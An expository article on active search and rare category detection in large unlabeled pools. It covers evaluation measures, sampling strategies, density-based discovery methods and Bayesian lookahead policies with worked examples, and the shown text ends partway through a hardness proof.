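# Active search for rare positives in large unlabeled pools

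## The problem of finding rare items in a large pool

Active search is a family of methods for finding the few items that matter in a large collection when checking each item takes time or money. These methods pick items to check, then use the results to pick the next ones. Fraud investigators, drug chemists, lawyers and medical researchers all face this problem. Computers can easily store and compare the items, but only a person, a laboratory test or some other slow check can tell which ones matter. The methods come from machine learning and information retrieval, the study of how to find documents.

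The pool is the fixed collection of items to be searched. A positive is an item of the rare class the searcher wants, and all other items are negatives. A label records whether an item is positive or negative, and the budget is the number of labels the searcher can obtain. Before obtaining any labels, the searcher already has some description of every item, such as the words of a document or the shape and brightness of a galaxy. A model can use these descriptions to estimate which unlabeled items resemble the positives found so far. The search depends on this resemblance, because if the descriptions were unrelated to the labels, no order of checking would be better than any other.

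Suppose a pool of 100,000 documents contains 100 positives, and a search with a budget of 1,000 labels uses them all and finds 40 positives. Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of the pool that is positive, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of all positives that the search has found, here 40%. Precision is the share of selected items that are positive, here 4%. Lift is the rate of positives among the selected items divided by the rate in the group they came from, here 4% divided by 0.1%, or 40. Even a perfect search that used all 1,000 labels would have a precision of only 10%, because the pool contains only 100 positives.

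A gain curve plots recall against the number of items labeled so far. If the search found 25 positives in its first 200 labels, 35 by label 500 and 40 by label 1,000, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Its slope shows roughly how likely the next label is to find a positive. The last 500 labels yielded one positive per hundred, still ten times the random rate. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) recommends that lawyers read the curve this way, since they have to weigh the burden of further review against its value. Recall is harder to estimate than the slope, because a real searcher does not know that the pool holds exactly 100 positives.

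In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012), Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues searched 38,079 scientific papers for the 2,198 that had appeared at one conference, a prevalence of 5.8% by the paper's own counts, though it prints 5.2%. With 500 labels, their best policy found 187 on average, against an expected 29 for random choice. Its precision was 37% and its lift 6.5, but its recall was only 8.5%. Recall alone is a poor measure of a search on a small budget, since 500 labels could have covered at most 23% of the positives here.

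### Why random sampling fails

Labeling items at random is a slow way to find rare positives. In the example pool, 1,000 random labels find one positive on average, and the chance that they find none is about 37% (0.999^1000). A 95% chance of finding at least one positive takes about 3,000 labels, and 90% recall takes about 90,000. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, noted that when a class is this rare, 500 randomly chosen items will usually all be negative, which leaves a classifier no positives to learn from.

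How badly random sampling does depends on prevalence, which varies by orders of magnitude across the pools researchers study. The opioid litigation documents in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* have an estimated prevalence of 7.3%. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) studies text classes at about 1%. *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) searches a catalog of 1.4 million sky objects in which the smallest class has 24 members. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) aims to keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, which make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million of the pages, depending on the category.

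| Pool | Prevalence | Positives expected in 1,000 random labels | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid litigation documents | 7.3% | 73 | practically zero |
| Rare text class | 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| Example pool | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| Objectionable web pages, commonest category | 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Smallest class in the sky catalog | 0.0017% | 0.017 | 98% |
| Objectionable web pages, rarest category | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

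In the top rows of the table, random sampling is wasteful but can still find positives. From the middle rows down, it may find none, and a model cannot learn to recognize a class from negatives alone.

Searchers therefore begin with a starting set of a few labeled items, most often found by keyword search. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) describes legal searches that start from a single document: the top result of a keyword query, a relevant document drawn at random, or an artificial document made from the text of the legal request. None of these three starting points was clearly best.

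Attenberg and Provost asked whether people should keep searching for examples instead of labeling what a model selects. They removed positives from a pool of web pages until negatives outnumbered them 10,000 to 1. Neither random sampling nor a standard active method could then reliably find a single positive in 10,000 draws. Training sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives produced far better classifiers. On a collection of newsgroup posts, searching was as good value as model-selected labeling even when an example cost about eight times as much as a label. In the company's own practice, the ratio was closer to two. The experiments only simulated searching by drawing at random from known positives, and real people using a search engine would find a less even sample. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that an algorithm able to request examples as well as labels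 can, on some problems, do exponentially better than one restricted to labels.

A starting set can bias the search. Silcock and Löwe give the example of a search for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to use as a keyword. "Birth control" looks precise, but articles with that phrase lean heavily towards Catholic views of the subject. A search that expands from these articles may keep finding similar ones, a failure known as tunnel vision.

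### Why reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Active learning lets a model choose its own training examples. Somebody labels a few items, a model trains on them and selects the next batch to label, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Active search uses the same loop but a different rule for selecting the batch. The usual rule in active learning selects items to improve the model.

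Lewis and Gale introduced uncertainty sampling. Their classifier estimates each unlabeled item's probability of being positive, and a human labels the items with probabilities closest to 0.5. These labels should help locate the boundary between the classes, whereas labeling an item at 0.99 or 0.01 would probably only confirm the model's prediction.

Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with relevance sampling, which selects the items with the highest predicted probability of being positive. They used titles of Associated Press stories in ten categories with prevalences from 0.07% to 0.5%. Each method started with three positives and then selected 996 more titles, four at a time. The finished classifiers were scored on new titles by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. Uncertainty sampling scored higher in all ten categories, sometimes by a wide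 margin (0.65 against 0.20 for stories about Burma). But F1 doesn't measure how many positives each method found during the run, and Lewis and Gale thought relevance sampling reasonable for someone who mainly wants to see relevant texts. In a category with a prevalence of 0.1%, finding the three initial positives by random sampling would take about 3,000 labels, three times as many as the whole run used.

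Uncertainty sampling needs those positives to start from. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the word "bass", which on the internet nearly always refers to music and is orders of magnitude less likely to mean the fish. If every sentence labeled so far concerns music, the classifier has no fish class to assign any probability to, so uncertainty sampling uses the labeling budget on borderline cases among the classes it has. The paper's method first searches among sentences that resemble a dictionary example of each sense, and switches to uncertainty sampling only after it has found that sense in the pool.

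Even when the model has seen plenty of positives, the two aims pull apart. Suppose ten unlabeled items each have a 0.95 probability of being positive, ten others have a probability of 0.5, and ten labels remain. Taking the likeliest items yields 9.5 positives on average. Uncertainty sampling takes the others and yields five. (As long as nothing scores above one half the rules agree, since the highest score is then also the one nearest to one half.)

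Five is optimistic because it assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) point out in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* that when a class is rare, most items near the boundary are negative. In one of Silcock and Löwe's tests, on hate speech against religious groups, only about 10% of the unlabeled comments that the classifier marked as positive were positive. Uncertainty sampling is meant to improve the classifier, but in that test it led to a final F1 of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for random sampling.

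The greedy policy, which always picks the item most likely to be positive, tends to return near-copies of what the searcher already has and ignores how a label might improve later choices. Zaher and colleagues propose a compromise for people searching image collections. Their rule ranks all predicted positives above all predicted negatives, and among the predicted positives it starts with those nearest the decision boundary. The user keeps seeing relevant images, and the labels still give the model useful information. In their experiments on three image collections with many rare classes, this rule consistently produced better classifiers than the rival rules and covered more of the variety within each class.

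### Three goals that select different items

"Finding the rare items" can mean at least three things. One is active search, in which the searcher wants as many positives as possible within a fixed budget. Garnett and colleagues define the utility as the number of positives found, so an accurate model is useful only for finding more. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) also distinguishes active search from active learning, which chooses items to label to minimize the model's error.

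Rare category detection aims to find at least one example of every class, including classes nobody has seen yet. He and Carbonell (2007), in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, start with no labeled examples and give detecting new patterns of financial fraud as an application. The first example of a new fraud pattern is far more useful to an investigator than the fiftieth.

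High-recall review aims to find nearly every relevant item. NIST's *Overview* of its 2016 Total Recall Track, an evaluation run by the US standards agency, sets the target recall at "as close as practicable to 100%" and lists legal discovery and systematic reviews of medical evidence among the uses. The review continues until recall is high enough, so the budget depends on how long that takes.

The example pool can show how far these goals diverge. Suppose its 100 positives are of three kinds. Group A contains 200 similar documents, 80 of them positives of the first kind. Group B contains 300 documents, with 15 positives of the second kind, and group C contains 1,000, with 5 of the third. The remaining 98,500 documents are all negative. Suppose also, generously, that the searcher knows all this but not the labels of individual documents.

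| Goal | Labels in A | Labels in B | Labels in C | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active search with 190 labels | 190 | 0 | 0 | about 76 |
| Rare category detection | 2 or 3 | about 19 | about 167 | 3 |
| High-recall review, target 95% | 200 | 300 | 0 | 95 |

Active search stays in group A, where two documents in five are positive. Rare category detection leaves A after finding its first positive there and does most of its searching in C. With nearly the same effort, it finds 3 positives, one of each kind, while active search finds 76. The review covers all of A and B and reaches its target without opening any document in C. A review can therefore reach 95% recall and still miss one kind of positive completely. Real searchers don't know the rate of positives in each group and have to learn it from the labels they collect, which causes most of the difficulty.

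Variety can also matter within a single class. Zaher and colleagues compare thirty pictures of birds perched on similar branches with thirty of birds flying, hunting and nesting. Both sets contain the same number of positives. To measure the difference in variety, the researchers divide each class into 32 clusters by visual similarity and calculate the share of clusters in which the search has found at least one positive.

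Rare items are easy to confuse with outliers and with hard items. An outlier is an item that fits a model of the data badly, and most outliers are of no interest. In Pelleg and Moore's astronomy example, 99% of the anomalies in a sky survey are things like sensor faults, while the useful ones can form small, tight groups that do not look extreme. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rare items from hard ones. A model fails on a rare item because it has had too few similar training examples, so more data helps. More data does little for a hard item, which is ambiguous in itself, like a vehicle almost hidden from a self-driving car's sensors.

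Astronomers face the problem in sky surveys, where they do not know in advance which classes of objects exist. Theorists have worked out the best policy for a fixed budget. Chemists and materials scientists screen compounds and alloys for the few worth making. Lawyers need to find nearly all the relevant documents in a case and have some assurance that they have done so. Language models now do part of that reading, for instance in an archive of opioid litigation. Social scientists look for kinds of hate speech missing from their first examples, and medical reviewers must decide when they can safely stop screening abstracts. Developers of language models search training text for rare harmful passages, and search possible prompts for the few that make a normally reliable model fail.

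## Finding unknown classes in sky survey data

An astronomer starting on a new sky survey has no complete list of the kinds of object in it. Pelleg and Moore describe a survey in which current theory explains 99.9% of the objects. Nearly all the rest are artifacts, such as satellite trails or diffraction spikes from the telescope's optics. Only 0.001% of all the objects are worth telescope time. At these rates, their catalog of 1.4 million objects would contain about 1,400 anomalies, of which 14 would be worth telescope time.

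A program that lists the strangest objects first would bury those 14 among artifacts. But artifacts of one kind resemble each other, so once the expert has labeled a few satellite trails, a model can recognize the rest and move them down the list. The expert therefore names the class of each object instead of answering yes or no. In Pelleg and Moore's experience, people find this easier because they already sort objects into mental bins and dislike marking everything "bad" without saying why. The model doesn't use the names, so the expert can add, refine or delete classes between rounds. Pelleg and Moore score a method by the share of classes the expert has seen after a given number of labels.

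### How a mixture model hides a small class

Pelleg and Moore's methods start from a mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud, or component, has a center, a spread and a weight equal to its share of the data. The model's density at a point x (roughly, how common items like x are) is the weighted sum of the components' own densities:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

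The usual fitting procedure, expectation maximization, alternates between estimating the probability that each item belongs to each component and adjusting the components' positions and shapes to fit those probabilities. Once the expert has labeled an item, the procedure holds that item's membership fixed.

In Pelleg and Moore's example, 2,000 points form an X and another 100 form a small circle. The model has two bell-shaped components, and the expert labels 35 points per round. Without labels, the procedure fits one long, thin component along each arm of the X and counts the circle as part of one arm. A much better solution puts a small component on the circle and a wide one over the whole X, but the procedure needs labels from inside the circle to find it.

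The most obvious rule selects the points with the lowest density. These lie at the tips of the X, which are farther from the center of their component, relative to its spread, than the circle is. Labeling them hardly changes the model, so the next round selects more points from the tips. The rule reaches the circle only after the expert has labeled all the extreme points, and a real survey may have a great many of them.

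Another rule, a form of uncertainty sampling, selects the points that the model divides most evenly between components. These points lie on the border between the two arms, often close together, and their labels also change the model little. As with the word "bass", the rule selects borderline cases among the classes the model already has, where members of an undiscovered class seldom lie. Alternating between the two lists doesn't find the circle either, because the circle isn't near the top of either one.

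Pelleg and Moore's own rule, interleaving, makes a separate list for each component. Each list contains the points that most probably belong to that component, with the worst-fitting ones first, and the expert gets the top point from every list in turn. This removes the weights and the sum from the ranking. A point can fit its own component badly and still have an unremarkable total density, because the other components add to it. In the example, most of the points that interleaving selects lie along the arms, but two fall inside the circle, and labels for those two are enough for the model to separate the classes perfectly. (Thirty-five random points would have included 1.7 from the circle on average, so the example explains why the other rules fail better than it demonstrates an advantage over chance.)

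Interleaving's advantage appears when classes are rarer. Pelleg and Moore added a component of uniform density to absorb noise, and took 20 points from its list for every one they took from each of the other components' lists. They first tested the methods on 10,000 artificial points in ten classes, each half the size of the one before. Interleaving found all ten classes within five rounds of 50 labels each, while the ambiguity rule did worse than random choice. On Shuttle, a set of 43,500 space shuttle records in which the smallest class makes up 0.01%, interleaving found every class in five rounds, compared with eleven for the low-density rule.

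In the sky catalog, the expert would have labeled about 250 objects before seeing one of the 24 members of the smallest class, compared with about 57,600 on average if objects were chosen at random. However, the catalog came without labels, and the classes in this test describe the shape and size of objects. The result shows that the method can find a tiny group in a huge pool, but not that it can find an object new to astronomy.

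The method was not the best on every data set. On Abalone, random choice seemed the best strategy in the long run. This data set has seven physical measurements for each of 4,177 shellfish, and its 20 classes are ages, counted in shell rings. Pelleg and Moore attributed the result to noise, but the classes themselves may be part of the problem. *Rare geometries* (Kvinge, Farnell and colleagues, 2019) points out that exact ages make artificial classes. The processes that relate a person's body to their age are much the same at 33 and at 34, so physical measurements will hardly distinguish the two. A rare age in Abalone may therefore not form a cluster of its own.

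### Looking for sudden changes in density

Interleaving is supported only by intuition, and it depends on how well the mixture model fits. He and Carbonell dropped the model and worked directly with distances between items. They also allowed the rare class to lie inside the majority class, as it would if fraudsters made their transactions look normal. Their method relies on the abrupt change in density at the edge of a small, tight class on a smooth background. For a single rare class, the algorithm works as follows.

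1. Multiply the assumed prevalence p by the pool size n to get K, the expected number of rare items.
2. For every item, find the distance to its Kth nearest neighbor. The smallest of these distances, r′, is the scale of the tightest group of about K items anywhere in the pool.
3. For every item i, count the items within distance r′. Call this count nᵢ.
4. Score each unlabeled item by the largest difference nᵢ − nⱼ between its count and that of any item j within distance t × r′, starting with t = 1. A high score marks a crowded spot with an emptier one close by.
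5. Ask the expert to label the item with the highest score. If it is rare, stop. Otherwise raise t by one, which widens the neighborhood, and score again.

The comparison in step 4 keeps the algorithm away from the middle of the majority class, where density is high but changes gradually. Choosing the most crowded spot instead would often lead there. Widening the neighborhood lets the algorithm compare an item deep inside the rare class with the background outside it.

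With several rare classes, the algorithm computes a separate r′ for each and always works at the smallest scale among the classes it has yet to find. It also skips items very close to ones the expert has already labeled, to avoid returning repeatedly to the same cluster. It stops when it has found every class, so it needs the number of classes as an input.

He and Carbonell prove a guarantee for one rare class. They assume that the rare class fills a ball of radius r evenly, that the majority class is present throughout the ball and its density changes slowly from place to place, and that the searcher knows p. If the pool is also large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm will select an item with at least a one in three chance of being rare within ⌈2α/r₂⌉ rounds. It then keeps selecting such items for many more rounds. Here α is a distance large enough to link some item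 in the ball to one more than 2r from its center, and r₂ is a radius smaller than r that shrinks as the majority's peak density rises.

The figure of one third comes from the proof, which shows that the selected item must lie within 2r of the center of the rare class. That region contains the whole rare class, a share p of the data, and the smoothness assumption keeps the majority's probability of falling there below 2p. A random item from the region is therefore rare with probability at least p/(p + 2p) = 1/3. If every query were an independent draw at that rate, ten queries would all miss less than 2% of the time. But the algorithm picks the highest-scoring item instead of a random one, so the one-third figure may not hold for any particular query.

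"Large enough" is also a severe condition. The theorem limits how steeply the majority's density may change, and the required pool size grows as that limit gets smaller. Combining the two conditions gives, for data with d dimensions,

n > 2^(12d+4) / p⁸

With two dimensions and a prevalence of 1%, the pool would need more than 10²⁴ items, far more than any real pool contains, and each further dimension multiplies that number by 4,096. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may work on much smaller pools, though the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

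He and Carbonell compared their method with interleaving and random choice on two artificial and two real data sets. The first artificial set has 1,000 majority points and 10 rare ones. In the second, four small classes form the letters of "NIPS" (the name of a machine learning conference) near a large X.

| Pool | Items | Nearest-neighbor method | Interleaving | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
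| Ten rare points among 1,000 | 1,010 | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Four letters and an X | 3,541 | 5 | 1,190 | 83 |
| Abalone, 20 classes | 4,177 | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle, reduced, 7 classes | 4,515 | 87 | 140 | 512 |

The figures are the number of labels each method needed to find every class. On the first set, the nearest-neighbor method's first two choices were wrong, because with only ten rare points, a chance cluster of majority points can look just as dense. On the letters, interleaving did far worse than random choice. He and Carbonell suggest that the component for the X also covered some of the letters, so the points in those letters did not stand out as a poor fit.

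The Shuttle row isn't comparable with Pelleg and Moore's result because He and Carbonell cut the data to about a tenth of its size. The smallest class makes up 0.13% of their version instead of 0.01%, so it is about ten times easier to find by chance. The Abalone row is harder to explain. Both papers used 4,177 records in 20 classes, yet interleaving comfortably beat random choice in one and lost to it in the long run in the other. Differences in setup may explain this, since interleaving depends on how many components the model has and how it treats noise.

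Later work suggests that the comparison was somewhat unfair to interleaving. He and Carbonell gave it one component per class, so seven for Shuttle, which was probably far too few. Porter, Hush and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Interactive Search in Remote Sensing Imagery*, ran a simplified version on the full Shuttle set and got the best results with 200 clusters. They found that number by trying many settings against the true labels, which an astronomer with an unlabeled survey could not do.

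Porter and colleagues tested their own density score, which divides the number of items within a small radius by the number within a larger one to pick out local peaks even in sparse regions. On artificial data with nine rare classes that together made up 1% of the points, it found a member of every class with less than half the labels that ordinary anomaly detection needed. When the aim was to collect all the rare points, anomaly detection was better by nearly a factor of ten. On the Abalone dataset, the new score's best setting made it equivalent to ordinary anomaly detection. Their version of Abalone had 28 classes, five of which had only one member and so could not form a peak.

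### Searching without knowing the class sizes

The method assumes that p is known, which is awkward when the goal is to find classes nobody has seen. He and Carbonell tested the effect of errors by changing the assumed class sizes by 5%, 10% and 20% in either direction. The effect was small. On Abalone, understating every size by 10% required one extra label. But an astronomer guessing the size of an unknown class could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the tests did not cover errors that large.

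*Graph-Based Rare Category Detection* (He, Liu and Lawrence, 2008) introduced GRADE and a variant, GRADE-LI, which needs only an upper bound on each rare class's share of the data. An astronomer may well be able to say that no unknown class makes up more than one object in a thousand.

Other methods don't need to know class sizes. *Rare Category Analysis for Complex Data*, a 2023 review by Zhou and He, describes SEDER, which fits a smooth density to the whole pool and selects items where its gradient is steepest. SEDER needs no count K, because a gradient measures change at a point and not between neighbors at a set distance. *Category Detection Using Hierarchical Mean Shift* (Vatturi and Wong, 2009) describes a method that groups the data at many scales. Mean shift moves each point repeatedly toward the average of its neighbors until it settles on a local peak, and points that settle on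 the same peak form a cluster. Repeating this with ever wider neighborhoods merges small clusters into larger ones, and the expert can inspect anomalies from each level. The method requires neither the sizes of the classes nor their number, but a searcher who doesn't know the number can't tell when every class has been found.

GRADE also extends the search to graphs, where items are nodes and the data consist of links between them, such as payments between accounts. Distance has no obvious meaning there. GRADE computes a similarity between every pair of nodes from the matrix

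S = (I − αW)⁻¹

where W contains the links, scaled by how many each node has, and α is a number below 1. Written out, S equals I + αW + α²W² + …, so it adds up all the paths between two nodes and gives longer paths less weight. Two accounts can then count as similar because many short chains of payments connect them, even if neither has paid the other. Members of a tightly knit rare class end up close together under this measure, and the algorithm again looks for abrupt changes in density.

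Recomputing such a matrix after every new payment would be slow. *Discovering Rare Categories from Graph Streams* introduces two algorithms, SIRD and BIRD, for graphs that change over time. They update the existing results where the graph has changed.

All these methods still assume that a rare class is compact, and Zhou and He argue that this assumption is necessary. If the rare items are spread evenly through the pool, they write, no algorithm can do better than random sampling. If the majority class has narrow peaks of its own, nothing distinguishes a rare class from one of those peaks.

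### Learned features and high dimensions

The sky catalog describes each object with 26 numbers, but neural networks now produce descriptions, called embeddings, with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Methods that count neighbors can work poorly with this many dimensions. Points drawn from a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 lie about 1.8 apart in two dimensions, give or take 0.9. In 2,048 dimensions they lie about 64 apart, give or take only about 1. A ball of radius 60 around one of these points therefore contains almost none of the others, while a ball of radius 68 contains nearly all of them. Neighbor counts then depend mostly on small differences in radius, so density-based scores carry little information.

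Embeddings are rarely as bad as this, because a trained network places similar images near each other and its output dimensions do not all vary independently. Liu, Hu and colleagues, in *Interactive Rare-Category-of-Interest Mining from Large Datasets* (2020), searched 331,853 images from electronic games, each described by 2,048 numbers from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Their score divides an item's distance to its kth nearest neighbor by its average distance to the nearer ones. The score is high when a small group sits close together with a gap around it. The user does not have to know k and can try a range of values and inspect the results.

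Speed was the more immediate problem. On a server with 40 processors, He and Carbonell's method took 394 seconds to answer one query on the 58,000-record version of Shuttle, and more than a day on the game images. Liu and colleagues compute all the nearest neighbors and scores in advance, so each query needs only a lookup. Queries on the game images then took 0.6 seconds. The slow calculation still has to run once, but the expert no longer has to wait for it between labels.

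Extra dimensions also make a class harder to find when its members are similar in only a few of them. A new type of star might have a distinctive color but vary freely in everything else, so its members would look far apart overall. The tutorial *Complex Rare Category Analysis*, also by Zhou and He, describes an algorithm called PALM that looks for the rare items and the relevant features together. In a demonstration with 10 rare points among 1,000, it picked out the two relevant features from three, and nine in ten of the points it selected were rare. The searcher still needs prior knowledge, because PALM requires the number of rare items and the number of relevant features as inputs.

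Kvinge and colleagues, by contrast, expect their method to work better in data with more dimensions. It starts from a handful of known rare items and estimates the geometry of that set, in particular the number of dimensions in which it really varies. If adding an unlabeled item changes that geometry noticeably, the item probably belongs to another class, even if it lies close to the known items. This helps when a rare class overlaps the majority but has a different shape. The method cannot find the first example of a class, because it needs at least as many labeled examples as the class has real dimensions. Kvinge and colleagues think ten is a safe upper limit for the number of real dimensions in most cases.

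Another response is to change the embedding. *Contrastive Mean-Shift Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2024) builds mean shift into the training of an image network and also estimates the number of classes. The method works on pools that mix known and unknown classes, and it outperformed earlier methods on several standard tests. It is designed to sort every image into a class, whereas an astronomer with a small budget mainly needs to know which object to look at next.

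Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Active Data Discovery*, do choose what an expert should label, and they avoid estimating density. Their search starts with plenty of labeled images from known classes and none from the unknown ones. It first selects a batch A that differs as much as possible from the set P of known images. One of their scores for a batch is

Σᵢ max( maxⱼ∈A Sᵢⱼ − maxⱼ∈P Sᵢⱼ , 0 )

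where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j in the embedding. For each image i in the pool, the formula compares its best match in the batch with its best match among the known images, and counts only the improvement. An image that resembles something already labeled adds nothing. A second image of the same new kind adds less than the first, so the batch also tends to be varied. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and simple step-by-step selection comes close to maximizing many of them.

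When a batch brings no new class, the search switches to selecting images similar to the unknown-class examples it has found. In a test on handwritten digits, seven digits were known and three unknown, with 50 examples of each unknown digit in a pool of 7,150. The best version, which combines both aims in a single score, found all 150 by the fifth round of 50 labels, while random selection would have found about five. The two-stage search needs less computation and reached the same classifier accuracy in later rounds. The approach also outperformed uncertainty-based rules in similar tests on photographs, tissue images from colorectal cancer and missing subgroups of known classes. Those rules used labels on images from known classes that were hard to classify.

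The method depends on an embedding that keeps known classes apart from unknown ones, which Kothawade and colleagues name as its main limitation. The unknown digits, at 2% of the pool, were also far more common than the smallest class in the sky catalog, which makes up one object in 60,000. A batch of 50 with no new class would be normal there, so the rule for changing direction could end the exploration long before that class appeared.

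## The best search policy under a fixed budget

Active search values only the total number of positives found, although astronomers, for example, may want one object of every kind. Garnett and colleagues used Bayesian decision theory to derive the policy that finds the most positives on average. This theory compares actions by their expected payoff, or utility, under a probability model. Nobody can compute the policy for a realistic budget, so theorists also study how close a feasible policy can come to it.

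The model supplies p(x | D), the probability that item x is positive given the set D of labels obtained so far, and updates it after every label. The derivation works for any such model, but it assumes the probabilities are correct, so a policy that is optimal under a bad model may still search badly.

### Working backwards from the last label

With one label left, the expected final count of positives is the number already found plus p(x | D), the probability that the chosen item x is positive given the data D. The best choice is the item most likely to be positive, because no later choice can use its label.

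With two labels left, the value of labeling x is

p(x | D) + p(x | D) · max p(x′ | D, x positive) + (1 − p(x | D)) · max p(x′ | D, x negative)

The first term is the chance that x is positive. The other two together give the chance that the last item labeled is positive, averaged over the two possible labels of x. After seeing x's label, the searcher picks the item x′ that is then most likely to be positive.

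The same reasoning extends to any number of labels. If V_ℓ(D) is the expected number of further positives with ℓ labels left, then V₀ = 0 and

V_ℓ(D) = maxₓ { p(x | D) · [1 + V_ℓ₋₁(D, x positive)] + (1 − p(x | D)) · V_ℓ₋₁(D, x negative) }

Each step involves up to n items with two possible labels each, and every combination requires another calculation of the same kind, so the total work with ℓ labels left is of order (2n)^ℓ. For the example pool of 100,000 documents, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰ combinations with two labels left and 8 × 10¹⁵ with three. With the full budget of 1,000 labels, the number of combinations has more than 5,300 digits.

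Searchers therefore make the best choice as if only a few labels remained, and repeat the calculation after each label. Assuming that one label remains gives the greedy policy. *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) explains that this shortcut can leave out much of the later reward from what a label reveals, known as exploration. That reward can be almost as large as the remaining budget, while the immediate reward, known as exploitation, is at most one positive. With 500 labels left, a label that uncovers a large group of positives could lead to 499 more, but a two-step policy, which assumes that two labels remain, counts at most one of them.

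The same conflict arises in the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The gambler can keep playing a machine that pays well, but a searcher gains nothing by labeling the same item twice, so a positive helps the rest of the search only through what it reveals about other items. Garnett and colleagues note that Weitzman solved a search problem with independent outcomes in 1979, and that the Gittins index, which scores each machine separately, leads to the same policy. Separate scores are not enough when one label changes the probabilities of many other items.

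Another bandit method adds a bonus for uncertainty and scores each item by p + γ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the item's probability of being positive and γ sets the size of the bonus. Jiang and colleagues tried various values of γ and found the rule no better than two-step lookahead. One likely reason is that the bonus rises with p when p is below 0.5, so if every item in the pool is probably negative, the rule ranks items exactly as the greedy policy does.

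### How much looking ahead can gain

Garnett and colleagues illustrate the benefit of planning with three items. Two are linked, so both are positive or both are negative. Suppose the linked items have a 0.3 chance of both being positive, and the third item, which is independent of them, has a 0.4 chance of being positive. The searcher can label two items.

The greedy policy labels the lone item and then one of the pair, which yields 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70 positives on average. The two-step policy starts with one of the pair. If it is positive, the other is certain to be positive too, and the second label collects it. If it is negative, the second label goes to the lone item. The average is

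0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88

Both policies label the lone item and one item from the pair unless the pair is positive. In that case, the two-step policy labels the second item in the pair instead of the lone item, replacing a 0.4 chance of a positive with a certainty. This raises the expected number of positives found by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The lone item can wait because it is still available for the second label. The two-step policy would start with the pair even if the lone item had a 0.99 chance of being positive, though the gain would then be only 0.003.

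Larger groups allow larger gains from looking further ahead. Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two lengths of lookahead and any factor, there is a search problem where the longer lookahead beats the shorter by more than that factor. Their proof uses clumps, sets of items that all share one label. A policy that plans ℓ labels ahead can count at most ℓ positives from any clump, so it scores a clump of ℓ items as highly as a clump of a million with the same chance of being positive. If the small clumps have a slightly higher chance, the policy labels items from them instead.

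Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels, and the pool contains 1,000 single items and 1,000 clumps of 1,000 items each. Each single item has a 1% chance of being positive. The items in a clump share the same label, and each clump has a 0.9% chance of being positive. The greedy policy labels all the single items and finds 10 positives on average. The two-step policy compares the expected positives from two labels, which are 0.020 for two single items and 0.028 for starting with a clump (0.009 × 2 + 0.991 × 0.01). It therefore tries one clump after another until it finds a positive one, which takes about 110 labels on average, and spends the rest of the budget labeling that clump's items. It finds about 890 positives, 89 times as many as the greedy policy. Smaller chances and a larger budget raise this factor without limit.

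### Skipping items that cannot be the best choice

An exact calculation doesn't have to examine every item in full. Garnett and colleagues prune the search by discarding items that cannot possibly be the best choice. Their method requires that a negative label never raises another item's probability. It also requires an upper bound on the probability that any item can reach after a given number of further positives. Their nearest-neighbor model meets both conditions. It looks at the 50 items most similar to x and estimates

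p(x | D) = (0.1 + number of positive neighbors) / (1 + number of labeled neighbors)

so one more positive label adds at most 1 to the top and the bottom of the fraction.

Suppose two labels remain, and the two likeliest items each have three labeled neighbors, two of them positive. Their probability is 2.1/4 = 0.525. If neither is a neighbor of the other, starting with one of them yields at least 1.05 positives on average. One more positive label could raise an item's probability to 3.1/5 = 0.62 at most. An item with probability p is therefore worth at most

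p × 1.62 + (1 − p) × 0.525

which reaches 1.05 only when p is about 0.48 or more. The policy can discard every item below that level after this one comparison.

Garnett and colleagues measured the time for a single choice among the 38,079 papers in their conference search.

| Steps of lookahead | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 3 | about 146 days | 15 seconds |
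| 4 | about 30,500 years | 745 seconds |

Pruning does not change the choices, but even with it, each extra step of lookahead multiplied the time by at least about 50. At that rate, one choice with ten steps would take more than 350,000 years. Jiang and colleagues put the practical limit at about three steps.

### Why no fast policy has a general guarantee

Jiang and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee, for every problem, that it will find even a small constant fraction of the positives that the optimal policy would find, however small that fraction is. A policy is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

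The proof hides a "treasure", a large clump of positives, and encodes its location in the labels of a small secret set of items. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) gives a version of the construction that also covers utilities that reward variety. When the utility is simply the number of positives found, one of the paper's problems has a budget of 131,072 labels and a pool of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ items, made up as follows.

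- About 4.3 billion clumps contain 131,072 items each, and exactly one clump is positive.
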